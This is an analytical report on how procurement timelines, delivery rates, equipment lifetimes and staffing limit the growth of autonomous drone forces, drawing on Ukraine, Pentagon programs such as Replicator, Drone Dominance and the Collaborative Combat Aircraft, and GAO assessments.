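# How procurement delays, equipment lifetimes and staffing limit the growth of autonomous military forces

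## What counts as an autonomous force and how its growth is measured

An autonomous military force consists of uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels that carry out at least part of their missions without continuous human control, together with the people who operate and repair them. Armed forces have flown uncrewed aircraft for decades, but the war in Ukraine has greatly increased their use. Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them every month, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Other governments have since announced their own buildups.

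The measured growth of an autonomous force depends on what an analyst counts. Published totals often combine piloted drones with machines that choose their own targets, and single-use weapons with aircraft meant to serve for years. Many also include equipment that no unit has yet received.

### Levels of autonomy

Most of the debate uses definitions from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A remotely operated platform is one that an operator elsewhere actively controls. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, although it may track and home in on them by itself. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further human input. An autonomous weapon is classed as operator-supervised if operators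 can watch it and break off an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

The distinction therefore depends on whether a person or the machine chooses the target. A drone that navigates alone and steers itself into a tank is still semi-autonomous if a person picked the tank. Many ordinary homing missiles are also semi-autonomous weapons by this definition, so the legal categories are a poor guide to what belongs in a count of drones. Plans and press reports use "autonomous system" more loosely, for any machine that does part of its job without constant control.

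The level of autonomy matters to an estimate of growth mainly because it affects how many people each strike needs. A first-person-view drone is a small craft that its pilot steers using video from its camera. CSIS describes a typical strike team as a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. One drone hitting one target therefore takes three to six people. Software that flew the whole route could free some of them, but software that takes over only for the last few seconds frees almost none, though it may raise the share of drones that hit.

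Most of the drones in today's large counts are remotely piloted. Ukraine contracted for nearly 2 million drones in 2024, but only about 10,000 of them, roughly 0.5%, definitely used AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). The figure comes from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which also describes Ukrainian firms developing standalone navigation and target-recognition software that fits many kinds of drone.

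That share is certainly out of date. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for first-person-view drones and to 2026 for the longer-ranged "middle strike" drones that hunt supply convoys. The technology that has spread is terminal guidance, software that holds the drone on course to the target when jamming cuts the radio link. In 2025 it typically covered the final 100 to 1,000 metres. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that drones with such aids still needed an operator for tasks like identifying a target, so they count as semi-autonomous at most.

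Jamming has also pushed units away from autonomy. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable have no radio signal to jam, and they now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The cable keeps a pilot in control until impact, so these drones do not reduce the number of pilots a force needs.

Weapons that are autonomous in the strict sense exist but are rare. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that Israel's Harpy, a drone that seeks out radar emitters, arguably met the American definition in the early 1990s. Russia's V2U, which appeared in February 2025, can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator, but the extent of its autonomy is unclear. A CSIS paper says that no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that the V2U comes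 closest, yet later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. On the Ukrainian side, a drone engineer has described an attack near Bakhmut about two years ago in which ten quadcopters hit a couple of soldiers and a truck without any link to an operator. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* treats that account as the only evidence so far of deaths from a fully autonomous attack, and adds that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation.

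Under rules like these, counting machines is not enough to determine how autonomous a force is. Anduril, an American manufacturer, markets its Altius drone as able to run an entire mission under supervision, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the firm's chief executive said an operator must still approve each attack. A policy change or software update could move the same aircraft to a higher level of autonomy overnight, and it might then need fewer people even if no new aircraft were delivered. The categories may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to revise its directive within 90 days.

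### One-way, attritable and long-lived systems

The best measure of a system depends on how long it is meant to last. A one-way drone destroys itself when it attacks, so launches per month are a more useful measure than the number in stock on a given day. According to CSIS, Russia launched approximately 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025.

Attritable systems are cheap enough for commanders to accept losing them, but they may return and fly again. To estimate how many missions they can fly, an analyst needs both the number held and the loss rate. If a drone has a one in ten chance of being lost on each mission, it will fly ten missions on average, and a hundred such drones will fly about a thousand in total. Officials use "attritable" loosely and often apply it to one-way drones too.

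Long-lived systems include the medium-sized uncrewed vessels that the U.S. Navy has tested and the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to accompany piloted fighters. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* describes both. The relevant measure for these systems is how many are ready for a mission on a given day, which is always fewer than the number owned.

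Some machines fit more than one class. CSIS noted in its study of Ukraine that the first-person-view frame used as a one-way weapon can also drop bombs, scout or relay radio signals when fitted with different equipment. The Australian Army Research Centre's estimate that Ukraine built 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025 is therefore not a direct count of attacks, and it excludes every other type that Ukraine builds.

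### From announcement to usable force

Weapons announced in a minister's speech pass through several stages before a unit can use them, and their number usually shrinks at each stage.

| Stage | What marks it | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | An official states a plan or target | Money |
| Funded | A legislature appropriates money, or a ministry moves it from another account | A contract |
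| Ordered | The government signs a contract and commits money to it | The product |
| Delivered | The manufacturer hands the systems over | Inspection and testing |
| Accepted | Government inspectors confirm that the systems meet the contract | A unit to use them |
| Fielded | A unit trained to use the systems holds them | Spare parts, repair staff or full crews |
| Usable | The unit can operate and support working systems now | Only the order to use them |

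Mixing these stages is the most common error in judging a buildup, largely because of which figures are available. Announced totals come first, are the largest, and are the ones officials want to publicize. Figures for the later stages come out months or years afterwards, if at all, and armed forces have good reasons to keep the number of usable weapons secret. Analysts who need a number therefore tend to use the announced total.

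The gap between a program's overall target and its individual rounds of buying can be very wide. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program set out to buy more than 300,000 one-way drones, but the first of its four phases covered 30,000, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. After the second competition, the department planned to buy about 60,000 from the leading vendors (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). None of these figures measures how many drones were delivered.

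Contract awards can also be a misleading measure, because an award may come before the money. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced ten counter-drone awards worth billions of dollars. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards*, reported that officials had obligated (legally committed the government to pay) $50 million, less than one percent of the total, and the rest depended on Congress.

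Ukrainian figures need the same care. The headline of Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) refers to launches, but the article's figures are for production, with 1,000 drones a day planned and an actual average of about 300. Treating the plan as the current rate would overstate production more than threefold, and neither figure measures how many drones are launched.

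The evidence for China is thinner. A July 2026 Department of War memorandum, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, puts the output of America's adversaries at "millions of unmanned systems each year". That figure combines several countries' production of every type of system, so it can't be used to work out the size of China's force.

### The Central Command count

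On November 4, 2026, the department announced that the office created by that memorandum had delivered a "massive surge" of equipment that year to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reprints the statement. Most of the systems delivered were counter-unmanned aerial systems (C-UAS).

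More than 24,000 of the items, about 94 percent, were counter-drone systems. Just over 1,300 were one-way attack drones, and just over 100 were surface and underwater vessels. Treating the headline figure as the size of a new drone fleet would overstate the number of attack drones and vessels about eighteenfold. The headline figure includes both offensive and defensive systems because the memorandum put a single manager in charge of both.

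Counter-drone systems include both drones and rocket launchers. *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record* (Newdick, 2026) covers the Merops interceptor, a drone that the Army rushed to NATO partners. *Dozens of VAMPIRE Counter-Drone Laser Rocket Systems Heading To Mideast* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026) describes a set of 35 launchers bound for Central Command with 840 guided rockets as their basic load. That shipment adds 35 or 840 to a total, depending on whether one counts launchers or rockets. The department did not itemise its 24,000 systems or explain what it counted as one system. Its spending figure of about $782 million does not clarify the count, because the average of some $31,000 per item covers such different things that it does not indicate the price of any of them.

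The stages are also hard to tell apart, because the department used "delivered" and "fielded" for the same equipment, and an official quoted in the statement spoke of thousands of systems "operating". The Pentagon's own directive allows some of this, because it defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use or placing it into such use. Equipment stored in a warehouse could therefore count as fielded. A stricter and more useful definition requires a trained unit to have the system. The difference matters for the VAMPIRE launchers, for example. In early December the Army had found money for the rockets and said where the launchers would go, but Altman and Trevithick could not establish whether any launchers had arrived.

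### Two accounting rules

Once the classes and stages are separate, two rules turn the figures into an estimate. The first concerns the stock, the number of systems held at one time. Over any period, the change in stock equals deliveries minus retirements minus losses:

ΔS = D − R − L

Suppose an air force owns 100 long-lived drones. In one year it receives 40, retires 5 and loses 3. Its stock rises by 32, to 132, although the manufacturer correctly reports 40 deliveries.

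Every launch of a one-way drone is a loss, so stock and deliveries limit the pace of attack. With an initial stock of S₀ and deliveries of d drones a month, average monthly launches over T months cannot exceed S₀/T + d. A state with 6,000 drones in store and 1,000 arriving each month can launch 2,000 a month for half a year, but only 1,000 a month after that. Projecting the third month's rate past the sixth month would therefore overstate the rate by a factor of two. Projecting from a quiet period can understate later launches, because the state may be building up its stock.

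Under the second rule, the usable force (U) is the smallest of three numbers: the systems in working order (W), the systems the available operators can run (O), and the systems the available maintainers can support (M).

U = min(W, O, M)

If 105 of those 132 drones work, but the air force has operators for 70 and maintainers for 90, it can use 70. Delivering another 40 drones would not change that number. Training operators for 30 more drones would raise it only to 90, because the air force has no maintainers for the rest. For one-way drones, all three terms become monthly rates: drones ready to launch, launches crews can carry out, and launches support staff can prepare.

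The second rule is a simplification. Crews can work longer hours for a few weeks, and a technician may be able to fly, so a force can briefly exceed the limit slightly. Applying the rule to national totals risks a larger error. Suppose one brigade has 100 drones and crews for 50, while another has 50 drones and crews for 100. Together they have 150 drones and crews for 150, but they can use only 100 drones unless somebody moves people or equipment between them. Analysts should apply the rule to each unit or region first, then add the results.

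The public figures for Central Command cover only one office's deliveries over about ten months. They leave out opening stock, losses, and the numbers of operators and maintainers. The office's 1,300 attack drones average roughly 130 a month, which is the most Central Command could have launched per month on average, unless it also used drones already in store or supplied by others. Russia's 5,300 in a single month came from a whole country's war effort rather than one regional command, but both figures count one-way drones per month.

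## Estimating how long a new system takes to enter service

The procurement delay of a system runs from the decision to acquire it to its first useful delivery to a unit. Large American weapons have taken about eleven years on average. A drone that a factory already sells can arrive much sooner because most of the design work is done. An estimate therefore depends on which stages a system still has to pass. The fullest public record of those stages is the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

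### Where the time goes

In the United States, a military service writes a requirement, Congress provides a budget and officials award a contract. The manufacturer develops the system and the government tests it. Officials then decide whether to start production, and a first unit receives the system and learns to use it. These seven stages overlap, and problems in one often cause problems in the next.

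Setting detailed requirements before anyone has built a prototype adds years, because engineers must then satisfy a list that may be out of date by the time they finish. Changing requirements also adds time. The Navy dropped a large uncrewed surface vessel it had been developing in favour of a family of medium ones, after prototypes of the medium vessel proved useful for more missions than expected. Congress provided $2.1 billion in July 2025, but the Navy expected to approve the program's requirements, schedule and first cost estimate only by June 2026. In September 2025 the Secretary of the Navy also paused all new decisions and contracts for robotic and autonomous systems while officials planned a reorganisation. GAO found that the plan was still unfinished in January 2026, when the vessel program had no contractor.

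Officials have since described a $4.3 billion plan for companies to make up to 65 of these vessels available for lease by fiscal 2031. The Navy also intends to accept commercial shipbuilding standards where it can, so that more shipyards can compete. Both choices may shorten development, but the plan includes no date for a first trained unit.

Late or diverted funding delays new systems. The MQ-4C Triton, the Navy's high-altitude surveillance drone, received less development funding than planned in fiscal 2024. Mainly for that reason, the Navy delayed the first fielding of the drone's next upgrade by 18 months, to March 2029.

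Losing bidders can challenge a contract award. The worst recent example involves a jamming pod for a piloted aircraft, the Next Generation Jammer Low-Band, but the same rules apply to drones. Challenges delayed the program by almost four years and ended with the Navy cancelling the first contract and awarding a new one. Meanwhile, the Navy moved some of the jammer's funding to other programs, and officials told GAO that without more money the first pods could arrive up to a decade late.

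Work on Orca, an undersea vehicle about the size of a railway car that the Navy wants for laying mines, began in fiscal 2017. Boeing had trouble finding materials and building the pressure vessels that protect equipment at depth, and the prototypes fell about five years behind schedule. A test vehicle arrived in December 2023 and the first prototype in September 2025, more than eight years after fiscal 2017 began. The Navy accepted that prototype before Boeing had finished everything in the contract, so that sea trials could begin. It expected the other four by January 2027, more than a year later than it had forecast a year earlier. The Navy must still demonstrate the vehicles at sea and train people on them before it can field any.

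The Orca program tried to save time by reusing software that Boeing had written for an earlier vehicle. But the Navy had no rights to the software and could not inspect it, so the Navy depended on Boeing for every change.

The MQ-25 Stingray, a carrier-based drone that will refuel other aircraft, illustrates the stages of testing and production. GAO reports a two-and-a-half-year delay to its initial operational capability, the point at which a first unit can operate and maintain a system in its minimum useful form. The end of operational testing slipped by 26 months. Boeing had trouble building the first test aircraft and qualifying their parts, and a machinists' strike at its St. Louis plant from August to November 2025 delayed the test aircraft line by an estimated seven months. Officials postponed the production decision until after the first flight, which took place in April 2026, and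 approved production in May.

The Navy expects to finish developmental testing of the MQ-25 in early 2028 and cybersecurity testing in October 2028. It plans to buy three production aircraft before developmental testing ends. Overlapping testing and production saves time if the tests go well, but if they reveal a serious fault, Boeing will have to modify aircraft it has already built. Development also takes so long that suppliers stop making some parts before the aircraft enters service. The program has resolved two of the seven cases of obsolete components it had a year earlier.

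A force can also take years to complete after its first unit is ready. The MQ-4C reached initial operational capability in 2023, but the Navy was still testing the current version in early 2026. It expected to finish in May, eight months later than forecast, because it had to correct software and accredit a test range. In September 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general had found that the Navy was deploying aircraft with unresolved faults that could prevent certain missions. The Navy had deployed 11 aircraft of the current version by early 2026 and expects full operational capability by fiscal 2031, up to eight years after the first unit was ready. Estimating a force's size in a given year therefore requires the dates of both initial and full operational capability.

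### What the twelve-year average measures

For its 2026 assessment, GAO reviewed 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programs and reported that the average time to deliver a capability had risen to over 12 years. This is the total time from a program's start to its initial operational capability, not the delay beyond its planned schedule. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* gives an example of such a delay, reporting that the first 13 follow-on destroyers of the latest DDG 51 design are 55 months behind schedule.

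The average also covers 75 programs rather than 104. These are the major defense acquisition programs, most of which exceed $1 billion in research and development or $4.5 billion in procurement. Of these, 43 had reached initial operational capability, after an average of 132 months, or 11 years. Another 17 expected to take an average of 149 months, a little over 12 years, and the remaining 15 had no date or a classified one. Pooling the 60 programs with dates gives about 11.4 years, so the published figure appears to describe the programs still under way. Eleven years is the safer base for a forecast because it is an average of actual times rather than program offices' estimates.

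Those expectations are probably too optimistic. Of 32 programs that GAO examined more closely, two officially delayed their initial operational capability by about a year or more. Eight others postponed the tests or production reviews that lead up to it. Delaying these steps without moving the final date leaves less time for the remaining work.

The average also leaves out cancelled programs. Officials ended, cut back or recommended cancelling the Army's M-10 Booker armoured vehicle after more than seven years of development, the Navy's Constellation frigate after more than five, and an Air Force control system for navigation satellites after more than 13. A forecast should allow for the chance that a program delivers nothing useful, and it should be based on comparable systems. Most of the 75 programs are ships, missiles, satellites or piloted aircraft, so they are a fair guide to something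 like Orca but a very poor one to a small one-way drone.

The Pentagon has a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, for programs that can produce a prototype or field a system within five years. Of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology. GAO rates technology readiness on a nine-point scale and generally counts a technology as mature from level 7, at which engineers have demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions. Some of the 18 started at level 3 or 4, when components are still in laboratory work. Another 11 programs began without identifying which of their technologies were critical, so nobody could judge how ready those technologies were.

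Two aircraft programs that used this route had different outcomes. The F-15EX fighter began with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. A program to fit new engines to the B-52 bomber is now expected to deliver its first capability 14 years after entering the fast route. The comparison supports GAO's argument for mature technology but does not prove it, because the F-15EX is also a new version of a fighter that has been flying since the 1970s.

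### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The best American evidence for a shorter delay is the Air Force's uncrewed jet, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The Air Force announced in March 2023 that it would buy 1,000 of them (Rosenberg, 2024, *AFA 2024*). In April 2024 it awarded General Atomics and Anduril contracts to build and test competing designs. The General Atomics YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*). Each company took about a year and a half from contract to first flight.

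In April 2026 a General Atomics YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff. DefenseScoop reported that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics corrected the software, and flights resumed after about six weeks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. On June 17 the Air Force awarded General Atomics and Anduril production contracts, 26 months after the prototype contracts and four months ahead of schedule. Anduril claimed this was the fastest path from prototype to production for a fighter in more than 50 years, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Pentagon Awards Production Contracts for New Unmanned Aircraft*.

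The Air Force achieved that speed partly by ordering the aircraft before it had finished testing them. Anduril completed its first Ohio-built aircraft on July 27, but AVweb's *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* noted that both designs were still in testing and that no operational unit had them. The YFQ-42A fired its first air-to-air missile from its internal bay, at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, only after production had begun, as Stassis (2026) reported on December 1 in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. The mission software is further behind. Three companies are competing to supply it, and until the Air Force chooses one, which it plans to do by summer 2027, aircraft can leave the factory without being ready for combat.

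The early contracts have not yet brought forward the date of the first unit. Air & Space Forces Magazine earlier reported that the first aircraft were expected to be ready for combat in 2028. In June 2026 Trevithick found no updated delivery date, only that the Air Force had earlier hoped to have the first examples in operational service toward the end of the decade. If that means 2029, they will enter service about six years after the announcement and five after the prototype contracts, roughly half the average time for major programs.

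Much of the difference comes from work that the Air Force and other Pentagon agencies did beforehand. CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* lists six earlier research projects on autonomy and low-cost aircraft, which had run for about a decade by 2024. The aircraft will have taken around 15 years to enter service, counting from the start of that research. A state without a similar base of research is unlikely to match the five years from contract to service.

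On September 14, 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink set a target of at least 500 aircraft in service by 2032 (DefenseScoop, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, 2026). In June, the plan was for more than 150 by the end of the decade. The number of aircraft that must be delivered each year to meet the new target depends heavily on how soon production starts. In the figures below, "by 2032" means by the end of that year, and losses are ignored.

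| Pattern of deliveries | Aircraft needed per year |
|---|---|
| Even deliveries from 2027 to 2032 | 83 |
| Even deliveries from 2028 to 2032 | 100 |
| Steady growth from 2027 to 2032 | 24 in the first year, 143 in the last |
| 150 by the end of 2029, the rest over three years | 117 from 2030 |
| 150 by the end of 2030, the rest over two years | 175 from 2031 |

If the target means the start of 2032, the last pattern would require 350 aircraft to be delivered in a single year. Units also need time to accept the aircraft and train with them, so the final deliveries would have to come some months before the deadline.

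The factories could meet most of these rates on paper. *Anduril launches FQ-44 Fury serial production for U.S. Air Force* (Defence Industry Europe) reports that Anduril's line can deliver up to 150 aircraft a year in its current configuration. General Atomics built about eight and a half aircraft a month at its 2019 peak, or roughly 100 a year, but Defense One (2025) reported that output had fallen to about three and a half a month and that the company wanted more funding before it finished its new production lines. In October 2026, General Atomics brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing company, to help design and build fuselages (Singsit, 2026, *GA-ASI selects Spirit Defense for FQ-42 combat aircraft fuselage work*). Anduril's stated capacity and General Atomics' 2019 peak add up to about 250 aircraft a year, but neither company has yet built this kind of aircraft at near those rates.

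Too few orders may limit deliveries before factory capacity does. The Air Force asked for $996.5 million in fiscal 2027 to begin buying the aircraft. At $30 million each, the rough ceiling officials have given, that would buy about 33 if none of it went on spares or support. The real price is secret and reportedly lower. New F-35 fighters arrive two to three years after they are ordered, according to CSIS. If the drones took two years, the Air Force would have to order the remaining 467 in the budgets for fiscal 2028 to 2030, an average of 156 aircraft and up to $4.7 billion a year. The drones are simpler than the F-35, so they ought to take less time to build. If they took one year, the orders could be spread over four budgets, an average of 117 a year.

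The same budgets may also have to pay for the 500 Massed Modular Aircraft that Meink wants in service by 2032. The aircraft is a cheaper successor to the MQ-9 Reaper drone.

### Evidence from China and Australia

China has no public equivalent of GAO's program histories, so outsiders date its aircraft largely from photographs, parades and exercises. The GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, first flew in November 2013 as a prototype called Sharp Sword, and the Chinese military displayed it in a Beijing parade about six years later, in October 2019. The time from first flight to service was probably longer than that, because a parade does not show that a trained unit had the aircraft. It is unclear how long development took before the first flight.

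Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, developed for Australia, resembles the American aircraft more closely. It first flew in February 2021 and shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile in December 2025, nearly five years later. The YFQ-42A went from first flight to its missile shot in about 15 months, although its target was digital. Two aircraft are a small sample, and neither missile shot marks entry into service. Still, these timelines do little to support a forecast that another state will field a large combat drone within three years of its first flight.

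### Whether the 2025 reforms will shorten the delay

In November 2025 the Pentagon issued an Acquisition Transformation Strategy that aims to field technology faster than America's adversaries can. According to GAO, the strategy favours designs with replaceable modules, adjusts testing to the size of the program, replaces the formal comparison of alternatives that precedes many purchases, and would manage related programs together. It also describes a possible new route for buying commercial products that would deliver a complete "kill chain", everything needed to find and strike a target, within 24 months of a military request.

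GAO's assessment cannot show whether these changes work, because much of its information dates from January 2026, only two months after the strategy appeared. It does cover earlier attempts, including the six acquisition routes that the Pentagon introduced in January 2020 so that managers could fit the process to the weapon. In 2024 and 2025 GAO found that the department was struggling to carry out its reforms, and the average delay has since risen again.

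That average is a slow and somewhat unfair test of the 2020 framework, because programs that took 11 years and finished by 2026 must have started by 2015. The middle tier gives better evidence, since its programs began in 2018 or later under rules designed for speed. GAO saw growing evidence that these programs also were not delivering usable weapons faster. Staffing may also weaken the latest reforms, since most programs reported problems with their acquisition workforce and most were not replacing people who left.

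The Collaborative Combat Aircraft is weak evidence for the November 2025 reforms, because the program was already buying the aircraft and its software separately when CSIS described it in 2024. U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* presents the June awards as proof of "acquisition transformation principles", above all this separation. There is a reasonable argument for the method itself. If the software is late, the factory can keep working, and the Air Force can replace a weak supplier without redesigning the aircraft.

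The Pentagon has also accepted GAO's recommendation that fast programs start only with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately. Enforcing that rule would probably shorten the measured delay, but partly because engineers would do the early work before the program's official start. An analyst would have to count that earlier work to judge whether weapons are arriving sooner.

For now, a forecaster has good reason to shorten an estimate when a program has mature technology or a working production line, but a start date after November 2025 does not by itself justify a shorter estimate.

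### Choosing an estimate

A sound estimate starts with how long similar programs took and only then considers the details of the new one. Officials' dates are a poor starting point because officials usually assume nothing will go wrong. The American evidence suggests three starting points, all of which measure the time until the first unit is trained.

| Position of the program | Starting estimate | Basis |
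|---|---|---|
| Large new system with immature technology | 11 years or more from program start | Average of 43 completed major programs |
| Mature technology and a contract for prototypes | 5 to 6 years from the contract | Plans for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft |
| Production approved but testing unfinished | 2½ to 4 years from approval | Plans for the MQ-25 and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft |

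The first row is the most reliable because it covers completed programs. The other two are based on plans that could still slip. The Navy's uncrewed programs have slipped by between 18 months and about five years, so the late end of an estimated range should be at least 18 months after the official date. The official date for the first operational unit of Collaborative Combat Aircraft is around 2029, which gives an estimate of 2029 to mid-2031.

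The forecaster should next adjust for technical maturity, judging the system by its least mature essential part. An aircraft that flies well is of little use in combat if its mission software does not work. The forecaster should also ask whether the developers have tested the complete system in realistic conditions or only its components. The third check is whether production has begun. An aircraft off the regular production line is better evidence of this than a contract or a factory opening.

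Suppose a government announces a new jet-powered combat drone in 2027 and signs a contract for prototypes the same year. A demonstrator has flown, but its autonomy software works only in simulation, and no production line exists. Based on the record of major programs, the drone would enter service in 2038. The tested airframe justifies a shorter estimate, but the program doesn't belong in the five-to-six-year group because of its software. A range of seven to ten years, or 2034 to 2037, would be reasonable. If realistic tests of the software succeeded in 2029, the forecaster could make the early end of the range a year or two earlier.

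These starting points come from peacetime American procurement and apply to large, complex machines. A state at war may skip tests, accept more faults and send prototypes to the front, which can bring the first delivery forward by years but makes the equipment less reliable. For small drones already in production, most of the seven stages are finished before the buyer places an order. The time needed to build a useful force then depends mainly on how fast the manufacturer can increase deliveries and how fast units can train.

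## Estimating how fast deliveries can grow

Once a design works and a factory can build it, the growth of a drone force depends on how many drones arrive each month, which varies enormously between countries. Stone reported in *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026) that Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, expects Ukraine to build six to seven million small first-person-view attack drones in 2026, or roughly 500,000 a month. By late August, Metz's program had received 13,440 drones of the same kind, fewer than Ukraine would build in a day at that rate.

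### What sets the delivery rate

Like the usable force, a firm's monthly deliveries, d, are limited by the smallest of four numbers: how many drones the buyer wants that month (Q), how many the firm can assemble (F), how many it has every part for (P), and how many inspectors can check (I).

d = min(Q, F, P, I)

The part or production step that allows the fewest deliveries sets P. Suppose a firm has a large order for quadcopters, which need four motors and one battery each. Each month it can assemble 1,000 drones and inspect 800, and it receives 2,400 motors and 900 batteries. The firm can deliver only 600 drones a month because it lacks motors for more.

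Assembly is usually the easiest of the four to expand. In July 2025, soldiers of the U.S. Army's 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Germany learned to solder and build attack drones in a three-week course. The supply of parts is harder to expand because each part has its own factories and suppliers.

Orders matter partly because they persuade firms to invest. The Pentagon promised drone makers a "stable demand signal", which the U.S. Army explained as buying large numbers on a regular schedule over a long period. According to Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, the department pays on delivery. A small firm must therefore pay for parts, tools and wages months before it earns anything, and lenders are more willing to lend if they expect another order.

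Inspectors may examine a drone before the military can buy it and again after it leaves the factory. The Defense Contract Management Agency keeps a "Blue List" of complete drones whose supply chains the government has verified. War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026) counted 67 of them. Assessors take each candidate apart and compare its components with the manufacturer's list. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain*, they have found counterfeit parts, Chinese components, chips wiped to hide their origin, and an average of about ten software vulnerabilities per drone. The agency now wants to approve common components separately so that firms can reuse them. An official quoted in the Air Force Test Center's *DCMA champions ‘Drone Dominance’ objectives* said this would spare drones from "sitting in certification queues".

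### Replicator

In August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, the Pentagon's first attempt to buy small autonomous systems in bulk. She promised "multiple thousands" of attritable systems within 18 to 24 months. Two years later, current and former officials suggested the military had received hundreds, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*.

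Replicator's organisers tried to shorten the process that comes before production. In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and Sherman describe how the organisers looked for systems that the military services were already funding and had officials approve requirements together instead of one after another. Confirming a need and choosing a system to meet it normally takes one to two years. Hicks approved the first selection in December 2023, about four months after the announcement. That still left only 14 to 20 months to sign contracts, build the systems and deliver them.

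Money was also limited. The organisers estimated that they would need about $500 million a year, and Senate appropriators insisted that they use the normal budget process. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) lists a request to move $300 million from other programs in fiscal 2023, $200 million in new funding for 2024 and a request for $500 million for 2025. Hicks and Sherman contrast Replicator with the mine-resistant vehicles that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon bought tens of thousands of them, but they used proven technology, and a former manager of that program credited constant support from the top and "an almost unlimited budget".

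T.S. Allen, who directed the first part of Replicator until the summer of 2025, said that thousands more drones were on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line" when he left. If so, Replicator placed large orders, but the deliveries were late. The Pentagon would not release totals, and members of Congress complained of trouble getting information, so outsiders can't tell how many of those drones arrived or when.

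Hicks and Sherman also argue that Replicator changed how the Pentagon buys, and that its approach and funding survived a change of administration. The faster selection is a real achievement, although they ran the program they are describing. It did not speed up the factories, so a forecaster who sees a program choose its systems in four months should subtract the time saved from the procurement delay without assuming that production will also be faster.

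### The Drone Dominance Program

The Drone Dominance Program is easier to judge because it publishes a delivery tracker. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, runs the $1.1 billion program through competitions called Gauntlets. In February 2026, 25 firms brought drones to Fort Benning, Georgia, where military operators flew roughly 800 sorties. Eleven firms won orders for between 1,500 and 3,000 drones each, depending on their rank. The original plan, described in Defense and Munitions' *Taking steps toward drone dominance*, was to deliver 30,000 drones by July at an average price of $5,000 each.

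The firms were to deliver half of their orders in 2.5 months and the rest within 4.5 months. For *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, Roblin (2026) checked the tracker on August 25, more than five months after the competition ended. The June figures below come from Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026).

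| Tracker reading | Ordered | Shipped or delivered | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 20,000 | 2,960 | 1,040 |
| August 25, 2026 | 22,320 | 13,440 | 11,440 at most |

Only three of the eleven firms had finished delivering by August: Neros with 2,400 drones, Ukrainian Defense Drones with 2,000 and Griffon Aerospace with 1,920. Most of the others had delivered about half. All 2,000 from Ukrainian Defense Drones were still awaiting inspection, so at most 11,440 drones had been accepted. The number was probably lower, because everything delivered by Skycutter and ModalAI was also awaiting inspection. Roblin could not tell whether inspectors had found faulty components or the paperwork was slow.

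The delay may be a little shorter than it looks, because the five months are counted from the competition, and firms that signed contracts some weeks later had less time to build. Even so, the program clearly missed its July target.

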